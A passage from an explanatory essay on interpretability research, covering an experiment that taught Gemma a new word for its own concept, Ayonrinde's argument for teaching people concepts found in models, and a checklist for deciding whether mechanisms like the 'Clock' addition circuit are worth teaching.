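Hewitt and colleagues also tried to give a language model a word for one of its own concepts. They had Gemma, an open Google model, write several answers to each request and score them. Then they added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's vector, using pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in the new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good in that sense. The model could therefore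 combine the new word with "not", although the training hadn't included that combination.

This shows that the word affects Gemma roughly as intended. Because Gemma both wrote and scored the answers, the result doesn't show that a person has learned anything. Testing that would require showing people some examples and asking them to predict the scores of new answers.

In *Position*, Ayonrinde (2025) argues for paying attention to the learner. A good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person and well communicated, but researchers have concentrated on faithfulness. Ayonrinde proposes using a model's representations to teach people new and useful concepts, through either Pre-Explanation Learning or Mechanistic Socratic Explanation. Teaching someone about remainders and angles before showing them an adding network would be in the spirit of Pre-Explanation Learning,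 and the grandmaster study did not include this kind of preparation.

### Deciding what to teach

Before teaching a mechanism that someone has found in a network, it helps to ask:

1. Is the mechanism well enough established to teach as fact?
2. Who would learn it, and what could they do afterwards that they can't do now?
3. Could they get the same benefit more cheaply, for instance from a calculator or an ordinary textbook?
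4. Is any part of it useful for a different problem?
5. Which question could they answer only if they had understood it?

The Clock fails the second question for someone doing household sums. Fourier features do well on the second and fourth questions for an engineer designing number embeddings, but the third remains open until someone separates the effect of the circles from that of using one token. GPT-J's method as a whole fails the first question, because nobody knows how the model combines its two helices into one. A teacher could still present the helix, as long as they tell students which part of the method is missing.

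A mechanism can also be worth teaching when the answer to the second question is "nothing". *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* values understanding both for its own sake and for keeping up with increasingly capable models. Keeping up is still a practical benefit, though a delayed one, so the purer argument is curiosity. People learn how bees find their way home without planning to navigate by the sun, and few would call that a waste of time. It is at least as surprising that a machine can add two whole numbers by approximating an integral, because people thought they already understood addition.

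The Clock is also a clear counterexample to the natural assumption that anything that gives the same answers as we do must reach them the same way. Because the example is from arithmetic, most adults can check it for themselves. Learning about it won't make anyone better at sums, but it might make them slower to believe a model's explanation of its own work.

Learning the Clock takes time that a seven-year-old who is still learning to carry could put to better use. It is worth an hour for a student who already knows trigonometry and wants to understand how these networks work inside.
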